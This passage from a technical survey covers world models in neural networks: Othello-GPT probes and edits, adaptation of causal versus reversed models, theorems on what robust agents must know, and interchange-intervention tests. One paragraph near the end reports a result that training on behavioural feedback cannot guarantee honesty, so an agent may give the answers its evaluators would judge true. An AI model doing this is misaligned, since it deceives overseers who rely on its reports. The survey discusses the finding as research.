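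The separate subspaces are also compatible with the hypothesis of Kumar and colleagues. Shai and colleagues asked whether a network keeps its beliefs about different processes apart. Kumar and colleagues also ask whether it computes each regularity once and reuses the result. The three copies of Mess3 in the first experiment all followed the same rule, so one network could learn a single mechanism for updating beliefs and apply it to all three, while another could learn the rule three times. Both would have the same separate subspaces, but the second would count as fractured under Kumar and colleagues' definition.

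Fine-tuning reveals the difference between such networks. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly fine-tuned evolved and trained networks on one part of a picture, for example to open and close the skull's mouth. The evolved networks kept the parts left out of the fine-tuning largely intact, while the pictures from the trained networks deteriorated. The advantage disappeared when the change was an X painted on one side of the face, which has no counterpart in the evolved network's structure.

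A smaller test used the function y = |x|. Lehman and Stanley built a network by hand that computes both sides with the same mechanism, then fine-tuned it only on positive values of x, first towards a gentler slope and then back. The network still computed the negative side correctly afterwards if they changed the slope in five or more small steps. With a single large step, even this network lost some of its original ability.

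Gradient descent can also produce more regular representations if the training objective rewards them. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the first network's activations, and penalized the first network when the compression failed. A network trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly developed activations that better reflected the butterfly's symmetry. The researchers also applied the penalty to a transformer learning to divide in arithmetic that wraps around at 97. Such networks often memorize the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the penalty, the transformer typically learned to solve new problems in about a twelfth of the training steps it needed with only weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small.

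## Othello models and the board they are said to represent

Board games are another case in which researchers know the whole process behind the data. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Every move therefore changes the board, which determines the legal moves that follow. A list of moves does not show the board, but anyone who knows the rules can reconstruct it from the list.

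### A board found in lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million such lists, from games in which every move was a random legal one. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, without the rules or any indication that the squares form a grid. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A copy trained without the games that began with one particular first move, out of the four possible, still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorized games.

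Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, which is not much better than knowing which squares are occupied and guessing the colour of each disc. The list of moves shows which squares are occupied, and an average of 34 of the 64 squares hold a disc over a full game, so guessing their colours would give an error rate of about 27%. Non-linear probes (small two-layer networks) misclassified only 1.7% of squares on the trained network, and about 25% on an untrained one.

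To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square. They chose squares whose colour affected the legal moves, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal prediction as an error. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

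### Black and white, mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work if each disc is labelled "mine" when it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" when it belongs to the opponent, rather than black or white. With these labels, the best accuracy of a linear probe rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, above the 98.7% that non-linear probes reached for colours.

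The difference shows on a single square. At the start, white has discs on D5 and E4, and black on D4 and E5.

| | Disc on D5 | Next to move | Label of D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | white | Black | yours |
| 1. Black plays C5 | black | White | yours |
| 2. White plays C4 | black | Black | mine |
| 3. Black plays D3 | black | White | yours |

The first move flips the disc but leaves its label unchanged. The next two moves do not touch the disc, but its label changes each time.

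If a network labels discs "mine" or "yours", D5 is black when it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. No weighted sum can express that condition, so a linear probe for colour does little better than guessing. A non-linear probe can combine the label with the turn, which is why Li and colleagues found the board but concluded that its representation was essentially non-linear. The experimenters chose to look for colour, but the network did not need it, because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". A researcher who had tried only linear probes for colour would have concluded that the network did not represent the board.

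Edits also became simple with the new labels. Adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding the direction for "empty" reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

The earlier edits worked even though they targeted colours. The player to move is fixed at any one point in a game, so changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "yours" to "mine", or the reverse. Distinguishing the two codings would require moving activations from one turn to another. Suppose a researcher copies the activations for D5 from after move 2 to after move 3. The disc is black both times, so under a colour coding nothing should change. Under the relative coding, the copied "mine" would now assign the disc to White, and the network should add B5, D2 and F5 to White's legal moves.

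### Many local rules

Like the transformers that tracked shuffled objects, Othello-GPT has too few layers to update the board one move at a time, since a game can last 60 moves. Nanda and colleagues found that some of its attention heads attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2024 analysis that found neurons following local rules. One such rule is that if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the player who moved. This is a reasonable guess, because trapping discs in that line is one way to make A4 legal. But the rule does not depend on who owned the discs. If B4 already belonged to the player who moved, the move traps nothing in that line and C4 may still belong to the other player, in which case other rules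 have to outweigh this one.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. In one late layer, short decision trees (chains of yes/no questions about the board and the last move) predicted the activations of 913 of 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7. Many neurons responded to a particular line of discs that makes a square playable. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one line, the probability of playing on the square fell by an average of 0.057 if that line made the move legal, and by 0.031 if a different line did. It fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of the first set of cases and 1.5% of the second. The neurons therefore affect moves roughly as the rules suggest, but other mechanisms usually keep the move available.

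Vafa and colleagues cite the 2024 analysis as evidence that the network uses heuristics rather than a coherent world model. That contrast seems too sharp. The rules describe how the network works out the board and uses it. Because a network with eight layers has to check all the squares in parallel, even a flawless method would look like a large collection of local checks. The rule about A4 does depart from the game's causal structure, though. It bypasses the previous board (regrouped steps) and uses "occupied" where the game uses ownership (substituted variables).

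The order of computation can also change late in a game. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the first at which the network's provisional predictions matched the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes came first, and did so more often towards the end. Most of the remaining empty squares are likely to be playable by then, so a cruder calculation may be enough. In these cases the network computes an effect of the board before the board itself, although there is no evidence that it derives the board from the moves. Edits to the board representation after move 30 reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network still used the board in this phase.

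The network is also least reliable late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability it gave to illegal moves rose over the game to 7.1% at move 58.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied their inductive bias probe to Othello, giving each board a random label (0 or 1) and fine-tuning each copy of a network on 100 move lists. Two scores summarize how the copies label other lists:

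respecting state = P(same label | same board)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same label | different boards)

The researchers rescaled both scores so that 1 is ideal and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary because a network that labels everything 0 gets a perfect score for respecting state, even though it doesn't distinguish between any states.

| Network | Respecting, untrained | Respecting, trained | Distinguishing, untrained | Distinguishing, trained |
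|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

The last three are more elaborate networks that also carry a state forward. Assuming the rescaling is linear, the trained transformer gave the same label to about 85% of pairs with the same board. It gave different labels to about 31% of pairs with different boards, compared with 50% for an ideal learner. Learning to play had not made it better at giving identical boards the same label, and had made it worse at telling different boards apart.

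An untrained transformer can do this well because discs never leave an Othello board, so two lists of moves that lead to the same board always contain the same moves in a different order. A network can therefore treat such lists alike by ignoring the order, without representing who owns any disc. Vafa and colleagues tried to rule this out by using only reorderings of a single ten-move opening. However, the inputs also included shorter beginnings of these lists, which often contain different moves, so ignoring the order still helps.

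The drop in the other score needs a different explanation. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by which moves are legal. Their simplest illustration is a walker on a line of five positions, who can step left, step right or stay, but cannot step off either end. Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves, so a network can predict the next move without telling them apart. The same happens in Othello. Suppose A1 belongs to the player about to move, A3 belongs to the opponent and A4 is empty. Playing A4 is then legal whoever owns the disc on A2. If no other move depends on A2, the two possible boards have the same legal moves but different numbers of black discs.

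Pairs of different boards with the same legal moves can show whether a network represents the board or only the legal moves. When the legal moves differ, both kinds of network have a reason to respond differently. The trained transformer's score for distinguishing states was 0.458 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. For the walker, the scores were 0.626 and 0.710. The score was lower for boards with the same legal moves in all five architectures on both tasks.

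This supports grouping by legal moves, but it explains little of the transformer's low score in Othello. The overall score of 0.624 is almost the same as the 0.625 for boards with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves can have made up only about 1% of the total. The transformer also failed to separate many boards that it had to tell apart in order to play. Vafa and colleagues report this comparison only for trained networks. Boards with the same legal moves may resemble each other in other ways, so an untrained network might show a gap as well.

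A low score also doesn't show that a network has lost the information. The simple recurrent network has to keep any difference between boards that will matter later in its hidden state. It predicted legal moves 99.2% of the time, yet it had the largest gap in Othello, 0.521 against 0.798.

(On the walker task, the trained transformer scored 0.483 for respecting and 0.677 for distinguishing, and the LSTM 0.782 and 0.921. Scores were high for very short lines and fell as positions were added, while every network's top prediction remained legal.)

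### Edits and new tasks

Successful edits show that a network uses its board representation to predict legal moves, the task it was trained on, while the fine-tuning scores concern what it relies on in a new task with few examples. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg argue that a world model should be judged by a network's internals, not its behaviour, because a look-up table could predict a game of tic-tac-toe perfectly without modelling it. By their criteria, there is a good case that Othello-GPT's board representation is emergent, because the legal moves alone do not determine the board.

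The edits do not show how the model treats different boards with the same legal moves, because researchers deliberately avoid such cases. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, required every edit to change the set of legal moves, since otherwise it would have no visible effect to measure. Their study otherwise strengthens the case that the model represents a board. Ordinary linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that instead combines a list of numbers for each square with a list for each label. It classified 99% of squares correctly with 57.5% as many parameters, and the original directions could be recovered from it. Edits made using these lists left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once.

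Probes give some evidence about the squares that edits miss. A probe with 99.6% accuracy gets about one square wrong in every four boards on average, so it must usually be right even about discs that make no difference to the next move. The activations also contain more than the board, since Nanda and colleagues could read from them which discs the last move had turned over. Two move sequences that reach the same board can therefore produce different activations. Fine-tuning may use that difference, which would lower a network's score for respecting state even if it represents the board accurately.

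Vafa and colleagues also trained their networks on three new questions about the board that could not be answered from the legal moves alone. The transformer that had already learned to play did better on all three than one starting from random weights.

| Question | Untrained | Trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more black or more white discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
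| Does Black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning to predict legal moves had evidently given the network something about the whole board that it could reuse.

Vafa and colleagues write that networks with better inductive bias scores transfer better to these questions. As evidence, they divide the score for respecting state by one minus the score for distinguishing state, and correlate this ratio with performance on each question. They report the correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores for all ten networks gives about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for accuracy, so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse. The untrained recurrent network's extreme ratio accounts for much of this, but the correlations are also negative among the five trained networks.

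The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 500 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer's score for distinguishing states rose from 0.624 to 0.853, while its score for respecting them fell from 0.703 to 0.578. The two scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a network has a board representation it can use on other tasks. The transfer results suggest that this network had one.

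### Larger models and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. When trained on the full set of random games, all of them made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary text did not generally help and often made the models worse.

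Yuan and Søgaard also found that a linear map could closely align different models' activations, which they consider stronger evidence than probe results that the models represent a board. However, they took the activations from the final layer, just before the prediction. Models that predict the same legal moves could have similar activations there whether or not they represent the same board.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on mixtures of two games, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Probes trained on one game could edit the network's representation of the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probes, so the network used largely the same board representation for both. When the same moves lead to different boards under the two sets of rules, the network has to identify the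 game. Chawla and colleagues found a mechanism in the middle layers that represents which game is being played, and by changing it they could control which rules the network applied. The network thus kept the state of the board partly separate from the rules that change it, as the games do.

The quality of the board representation also depends on the training games. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 140,000 games by human players, most of them from championships. It made illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and non-linear probes misclassified at least 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% for the network trained on random games. Cao and colleagues describe later work in which a network of this kind predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When experimenters replaced even a small share of the network's moves with other legal ones,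 most of the resulting games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Strong players reach a much narrower range of boards than random play does, so a network trained on their games may be able to rely on regularities that hold only for those boards.

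## Adapting when the environment changes

Shortcuts that work in one environment can fail in another, as with the Othello network trained on championship games. This is the main reason to expect networks to move towards causal structure. When the environment changes, a model that follows the causes may need only a small repair, while one that reverses cause and effect may need changes throughout.

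### Independent mechanisms

The argument assumes that each factor in a causal factorization represents a separate mechanism in the world, and that most changes affect only one or a few mechanisms. If burglaries become ten times as common, the alarm and the neighbours' hearing stay the same, so only one of the ten numbers in the causal version of the alarm example changes.

If the variables are ordered Mary, John, alarm, burglary, earthquake, nine of the thirteen numbers change. Mary calls more often, a call from either neighbour becomes stronger evidence of an alarm, and the probability of a burglary given an alarm rises from 0.37 to 0.86. The four numbers for the earthquake stay the same because they are conditional on whether there was a burglary.

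Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) say in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* that most machine learning has this weakness. A typical system infers a cause (the label) from its effects (the observations). They propose using such a system only to suggest hypotheses, and checking each one with a causal model.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* describes how the reversed direction does benefit from unlabelled examples, and *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) extends this to adapting to new environments and learning several tasks at once. For example, the owner can take a sudden rise in calls as a sign that the old estimates are out of date, before anyone finds out which calls were about burglaries.

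### Nine numbers or ninety-nine

In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) turned this argument into a test of causal direction. Suppose A causes B and each has ten possible values. A distribution over ten values has nine free numbers, because the probabilities add up to one.

| | Causal model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|
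| First factor | P(A): 9 | P(B): 9 |
| Second factor | P(B \| A): 10 × 9 = 90 | P(A \| B): 10 × 9 = 90 |
| Total | 99 | 99 |
| To update if only P(A) changes | 9 | up to 99 |

Both models are the same size and fit a fixed distribution equally well. Bengio and colleagues fitted both to plenty of data, then changed P(A) and updated the models on new examples, one at a time. They repeated this for 100 original distributions with 100 changes each. The causal model typically adapted faster, with the largest difference in the first 10 to 20 examples. With enough new data, the two became equally good again.

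To infer an unknown direction, they gave the causal hypothesis a weight w between 0 and 1 and adjusted it to lower

R = −log [w × L(A→B) + (1 − w) × L(B→A)]

where each L is the probability that a model gave to the new examples while it was adapting. Lowering R shifts weight to the model that adapted better. The method does not need to know what changed, but it does need changes that favour the correct direction.

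### When the advantage fails

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, point out that counting parameters is not enough, because the usual guarantees for gradient descent don't depend on how many parameters have to change. They depend on how far the parameters have to move. After T examples, the average excess loss is at most

(d² / c + c × B²) / (2√T)

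where d is the distance between the old parameters and the best new ones, c sets the step size and B limits the size of each update.

If only the cause's distribution changes, this distance does favour the causal model. The parameters here are log-probabilities, up to a constant, and Bayes' rule gives

log P(a | b) = log P(a) + log P(b | a) − log P(b)

The last term is the same for every value of a, so normalizing the probabilities cancels it. Any change in log P(a) therefore appears in full in the reversed model's list for each value of b. With ten values of b, there are ten such lists, so d² is at least ten times as large. For example, doubling the odds of one cause relative to the other nine gives a d² of 0.43 for the causal model and at least 4.3 for the reversed one.

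The reversed model can instead adapt faster if someone sets the effect directly, regardless of the cause. Suppose A and B were initially independent, and only the distribution of B changes. The reversed model then has to update only the nine numbers for P(B), while the causal model has to make the same correction in all ten of its lists, or 90 numbers. More generally, Le Priol and colleagues prove that the causal model is closer to its new optimum only if the new distribution of the effect falls within a region that depends on the old distributions.

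In Le Priol and colleagues' experiments with 20 values, the causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause, and the reversed model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The causal model did better over an equal mixture of both. But these results depended on how they drew the random distributions. Their main method, which Bengio and colleagues had also used, makes effects more evenly distributed than causes. With ten values, this difference was enough to identify the causal direction from data collected before any change, with an error rate of about 0.1%. When they removed this clue, the causal model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause, and neither model had a clear advantage after changes to the effect.

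They also changed how the effect responds to just one value of the cause. Counting parameters predicts about a twentyfold advantage for the causal model, but they found no significant advantage.

Later work also found mixed results. In *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022), causal models adapted only slightly faster than other structured models, although they mostly updated the parts that the change affected. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) added a third variable and found that models of the two directions adapt equally fast when the change affects only a factor that both models share.

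In the two-variable experiments, the researchers chose each model's factorization by hand. An ordinary network has no such factorization, and training in one fixed environment does not reward it for being easy to adapt. The network trained on forward text adapted slightly faster to certain changes, and the force rule recovers from a push sooner than a fitted ellipse. However, neither network had trained on such changes.

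### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considered agents that cope with changes without any retraining. An agent has a policy, a rule that turns its observations into decisions, and tries to get a high utility, a number that scores the outcome. Its regret is the difference between the average utility of the best possible policy and that of its own. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

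- The world is a causal graph whose variables have finitely many values and include all common causes. The researcher knows which variables there are and how the utility depends on them, but not the arrows or probabilities.
- The agent's decision does not affect any of the variables that influence the utility.
- No single policy is best for every distribution of the variables.
- The agent receives a description of each change and then has a regret of at most δ. This must hold for every "local" intervention, which fixes or relabels the values of any variables, and for every random mixture of such interventions. It must also hold when some of the agent's observations are hidden.

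If they hold, then for almost all such worlds the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal graph and its conditional probabilities. The bound on the error in each probability is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Weak links may be missing from the graph. *Math for AI safety* (2026) specifies that the model covers only the part of the environment relevant to the utility.

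"Almost all" excludes finely tuned worlds, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

### Extracting the model from decisions

The method looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the owner of the house can send a guard. The visit costs 1 unit, but is worth 2 units if there is a burglary and another 2 if the alarm has gone off. The net gain from sending the guard is therefore:

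| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No burglary | −1 | 1 |
| Burglary | 1 | 3 |

A researcher wants to know how likely the agent thinks the alarm is to respond to a burglary. She tells the agent that someone will stage a burglary with probability q, and will otherwise make sure that there is neither a burglary nor an alarm. If the alarm responds to a burglary with probability p, the expected gain from sending the guard is

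q × (1 + 2p) − (1 − q)

This is zero at q = 1 / (2 + 2p). She tries many values of q and finds that the agent starts sending the guard at 0.258, so p must be 0.94. Leaving earthquakes out of the model, an optimal agent would give these results:

| With probability q | Otherwise | Decision switches at q = | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage a burglary | Neither | 0.258 | Alarm: 0.94 |
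| Prevent any burglary | Both | 0.7506 | Alarm: 0.0016 |
| Set off the alarm | Neither | 0.4995 | Burglary: 0.001 |
| Disable the alarm | Both | 0.7504 | Burglary: 0.001 |

The arrow runs from burglary to alarm because the alarm depends on whether there is a burglary, not the reverse. An agent that treated an alarm set off by a technician as evidence of a burglary would use a probability of 0.37 in the third row. It would start sending the guard when q reached about 0.36, and its regret would be about 0.27 units for values of q just above that.

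Some errors cause much less regret. An agent that assumed burglaries never happen unless someone stages one would switch at 0.5 in the third row instead of 0.4995, and its regret would be at most 0.001. A researcher who knows only that the regret is small cannot rule out that the agent ignores such rare events.

### Extensions to actions and goals

Most agents affect their environment, but the theorem assumes they don't. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this assumption, so the result can also apply to agents such as a factory robot that moves and transforms objects.

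The theorem also assumes that the agent receives a description of every change. The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that this is unrealistic, since real agents have to notice changes through their senses. One of the researchers who proved the theorem replied that adapting without a description is strictly harder. An agent that can do so could also adapt with a description, by ignoring it, so the theorem still applies.

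Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must know to achieve many goals in one unchanging environment. They assume that the agent sees the complete state and can reach every state from every other. In this theorem, a world model means the probability P of each next state given the current state and action. If an agent's success rate is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible for all goals with up to n successive sub-goals, its policy determines every such probability with an error of at most

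√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.07.

The extraction again uses choices between two options. Suppose a robot has to try a sticky door 100 times, and must commit beforehand to either at most k successes or more than k. If the door opens 30% of the time, then as k increases, a good robot will switch from "more than k" to "at most k" at around k = 30. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the trained agents failed completely at some goals.

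Richens and colleagues prove that, by contrast, an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not reveal anything about the probabilities, even if it is optimal.

The 2025 theorem also leaves open the direction of causation between variables at the same time step. If X causes Y within a step, an agent can plan perfectly from the probabilities of the next combined state, and these are almost always compatible with Y causing X. A general agent could therefore represent Y as the cause of X, so achieving many goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to changed environments does.

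Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, limited average regret instead of regret on every goal, and allowed agents to act at random. Links within a time step still could not be identified. When agents see only part of the state, their memory needs to distinguish only between histories that lead to clearly different outcomes in the tests. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem in the same two ways.

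*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) criticizes the 2025 theorem's class of goals as unnatural. It instead measures how much information a policy contains about the environment, an approach that also works for agents with only partial models of it.

### From behaviour to activations

For two reasons, these theorems do not imply that a capable network must contain a causal graph that a probe could find.

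A network may not meet the assumptions. For example, a network that uses the four-entry table has no regret in its training environment, but it cannot adapt to a change in the burglary rate. Richens and Everitt also stress that an agent cannot become robust if its training data do not reveal the causal direction. Many current systems fall well short of the required robustness. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested learned world models used for planning and found that success rates dropped sharply for most models under even mild changes.

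Language models train on text from many sources, including descriptions of interventions and their results, so they may come closer to meeting the theorems' assumptions than a network trained in one environment. But a model can score well on ordinary tests without having low regret under every mixture of interventions. The transformers that kept the Othello board partly separate from the rules fit the argument from independent mechanisms, but that evidence comes from inspecting the networks, not from the theorems.

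The other problem is that even a perfectly robust agent does not have to compute with a causal model. In the guard example, each variable has four local interventions: leave it alone, switch it on, switch it off or reverse it. An agent could store the expected gain from sending the guard for each of the 16 combinations of interventions on burglary and alarm. For any mixture of these combinations, it would average the 16 numbers, weighted by the probabilities in the description, and send the guard if the result is positive.

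This agent has zero regret after every change, so the researcher can extract the correct causal graph from its decisions. But the agent has no variable for the alarm and never works out an effect from its cause. A linear probe on its inputs could still recover the probability of an alarm perfectly, because that probability is also a weighted average over the 16 combinations. The researcher might then conclude that the agent estimates this probability before deciding, when its only internal quantity is the expected gain. The researcher could change the decision by swapping the expected gain between two inputs, but could not change an estimate of the alarm alone.

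The causal model needs only three numbers for the same task. With ten yes/no variables, the agent's list would have over a million entries, while a causal model in which each variable has at most two direct causes would need at most 40 numbers. Limited capacity is therefore a reason to expect a network not to use the list, but this argument is about storage and is not part of the theorem. It also doesn't imply that the network must compute in causal order, because a network could store the same joint distribution in anti-causal form, together with the direction of the arrow, and convert it with Bayes' rule after each change.

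The forum post makes a related objection to the term "world model". The researcher chooses the variables, and the method returns a causal graph over those variables. For example, questioning the same person about sodium intake and blood pressure, or about diet and life expectancy, could produce two different graphs. Neither graph would have to match the concepts the person thinks in.

Nayebi proves that, under certain assumptions, any two agents with regret near zero must represent the same distinctions, but only up to an invertible recoding. One of these assumptions is that the agents store no unnecessary distinctions. Researchers therefore cannot use the result to decide whether to look for "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours" in an Othello network, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one pair into the other.

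In a footnote, Richens and colleagues object to treating successful edits of a network's activations as evidence of a world model. They warn that this "risks circular reasoning", because requiring consistent responses to edits amounts to assuming that the network already has a causal model. The warning would apply if researchers assumed consistency, but they can test it, because an edit can fail to have the predicted effect. A more important limitation is that editing activations changes what the network represents about one situation, and does not show how the network would respond if the mechanisms in the world changed.

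A causal model extracted from decisions may also differ from what the agent reports. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study agents that act optimally after every change, which satisfies the strictest version of the 2024 theorem's robustness assumption. They prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee that an agent answers questions honestly, even if all the training feedback is correct. The agent may instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would judge true.

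## Testing which algorithm a network runs by swapping activations

An agent that averages sixteen stored numbers and an agent that derives effects from causes can make the same decisions, so we have to look inside them to tell them apart. We can propose an algorithm and test it by changing activations, as researchers did with shuffles and Othello boards. The theory of causal abstraction specifies when such an experiment supports the claim that the network runs the algorithm.

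### Two pairs of objects

Geiger and colleagues explain the theory with the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have used to test abstract thought in children and animals. The task presents two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and otherwise no. An obvious algorithm works out whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second does (B₂), then checks whether B₁ and B₂ agree.

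An interchange intervention on B₁ gives one input, the base, the B₁ of another, the donor.

| | B₁ | B₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: circle, circle; star, moon | yes | no | no |
| Donor: star, moon; circle, circle | no | yes | no |
| Base with the donor's B₁ | no | no | yes |

The answer after the swap is yes, although it is no for both original inputs, so a network that just output the donor's answer would fail. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If IIA is 100% for all the algorithm's variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for the swaps tested.

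To perform the swap in the network, the researcher has to know which activations represent B₁. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons represent it. One holds the first object's number minus the second's, the other holds the second's minus the first's, and both replace negative results with zero. The objects match exactly when the two neurons have equal values.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neuron. Suppose that yes is 1 and no is 0, and that one neuron holds B₁ + B₂ and another holds B₁ − B₂. The base in the table then gives activations of (1, 1), and the donor gives (1, −1). Copying the first neuron from the donor changes nothing, and copying the second changes both variables. But half the sum of the two neurons is B₁, and half their difference is B₂, so the researcher can compute (B₁, B₂), which is (1, 0) for the base and (0, 1)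 for the donor. Copying only B₁ from the donor gives (0, 0), which the researcher can convert back into activations of (0, 0) before the network continues.

The function that does this conversion is called an alignment map. It must be reversible, and it turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers, with a separate part of the list for each variable of the algorithm. *Distributed alignment search* keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and trains only the map, using gradient descent to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method, using rotations of the activations, and reported an alignment with an IIA of 100%. In the network trained on hierarchical equality, no set of individual neurons had corresponded to B₁ or B₂. *Interpretability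 at Scale* (2023) extended the search to also learn how many of the new numbers each variable needs.

### A switch and a lamp

Suppose the world has only two variables, a switch (C) and the lamp it controls (E). Two networks receive photographs showing both and must report whether the lamp is lit. In every training photograph, the lamp is lit exactly when the switch is on.

- Network 1 detects the position of the switch, derives from it whether the lamp is lit, and outputs the result.
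- Network 2 detects whether the lamp is lit and outputs that. On the side, it derives the position of the switch from the lamp, but nothing else in the network uses this.

Each network has one neuron for the switch, c, and one for the lamp, e. Probes read both variables perfectly in both networks. A researcher then runs each network on a photograph with everything off, and replaces one neuron's activation with its value from a photograph with everything on.

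| Neuron copied | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| c | e and the output both change to "lit" | nothing else changes |
| e | the output changes to "lit", c stays "off" | the output changes to "lit", c changes to "on" |

The swaps reveal the order of computation, which the probes could not. If the researcher tests only the world's graph, in which the switch determines the lamp, network 1 passes. Network 2 gives the predicted output only when the lamp is in the same state in both photographs, so its IIA for c is 50% if half the photographs show the lamp lit. This result rules out only one algorithm, and network 2 may still have learned how the switch and lamp are related. If she also tests the reversed order, network 2 passes every time. That test requires reading c with a probe after swapping e, because IIA normally compares only final outputs and c does not affect network 2's output.

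The test can therefore correctly find a reversed algorithm, but a researcher can still misread the result. Network 2 computes the switch's state from the lamp's. A researcher who reported that the network "believes lamps control switches" would be confusing the causal graph of its computation with the causal graph of the world, as in the example of phone calls and burglaries.

Matching the world's causal order also doesn't make a network more reliable. Given a photograph of a dead bulb with the switch on, network 1 classifies the lamp as lit, while network 2 correctly classifies it as dark.

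The example is easy because the researcher knows what each neuron represents. Since the switch and lamp always agree in the training photographs, a probe for the switch would also score 100% on neuron e of network 2. If she assumed that e represented the switch and the output represented the lamp, the swap would work, and she would wrongly conclude that network 2 follows the world's order. She can find out what e represents only by using photographs in which the two variables differ, like the one with the dead bulb.

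### A unit that is normally silent

When a variable is spread over many neurons, researchers often swap only a single direction, which is a weighted sum of the activations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a swap can have exactly the predicted effect by activating a part of the network that is normally inactive.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x through three hidden units:

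h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries x to the output. h₁ holds x but doesn't affect the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

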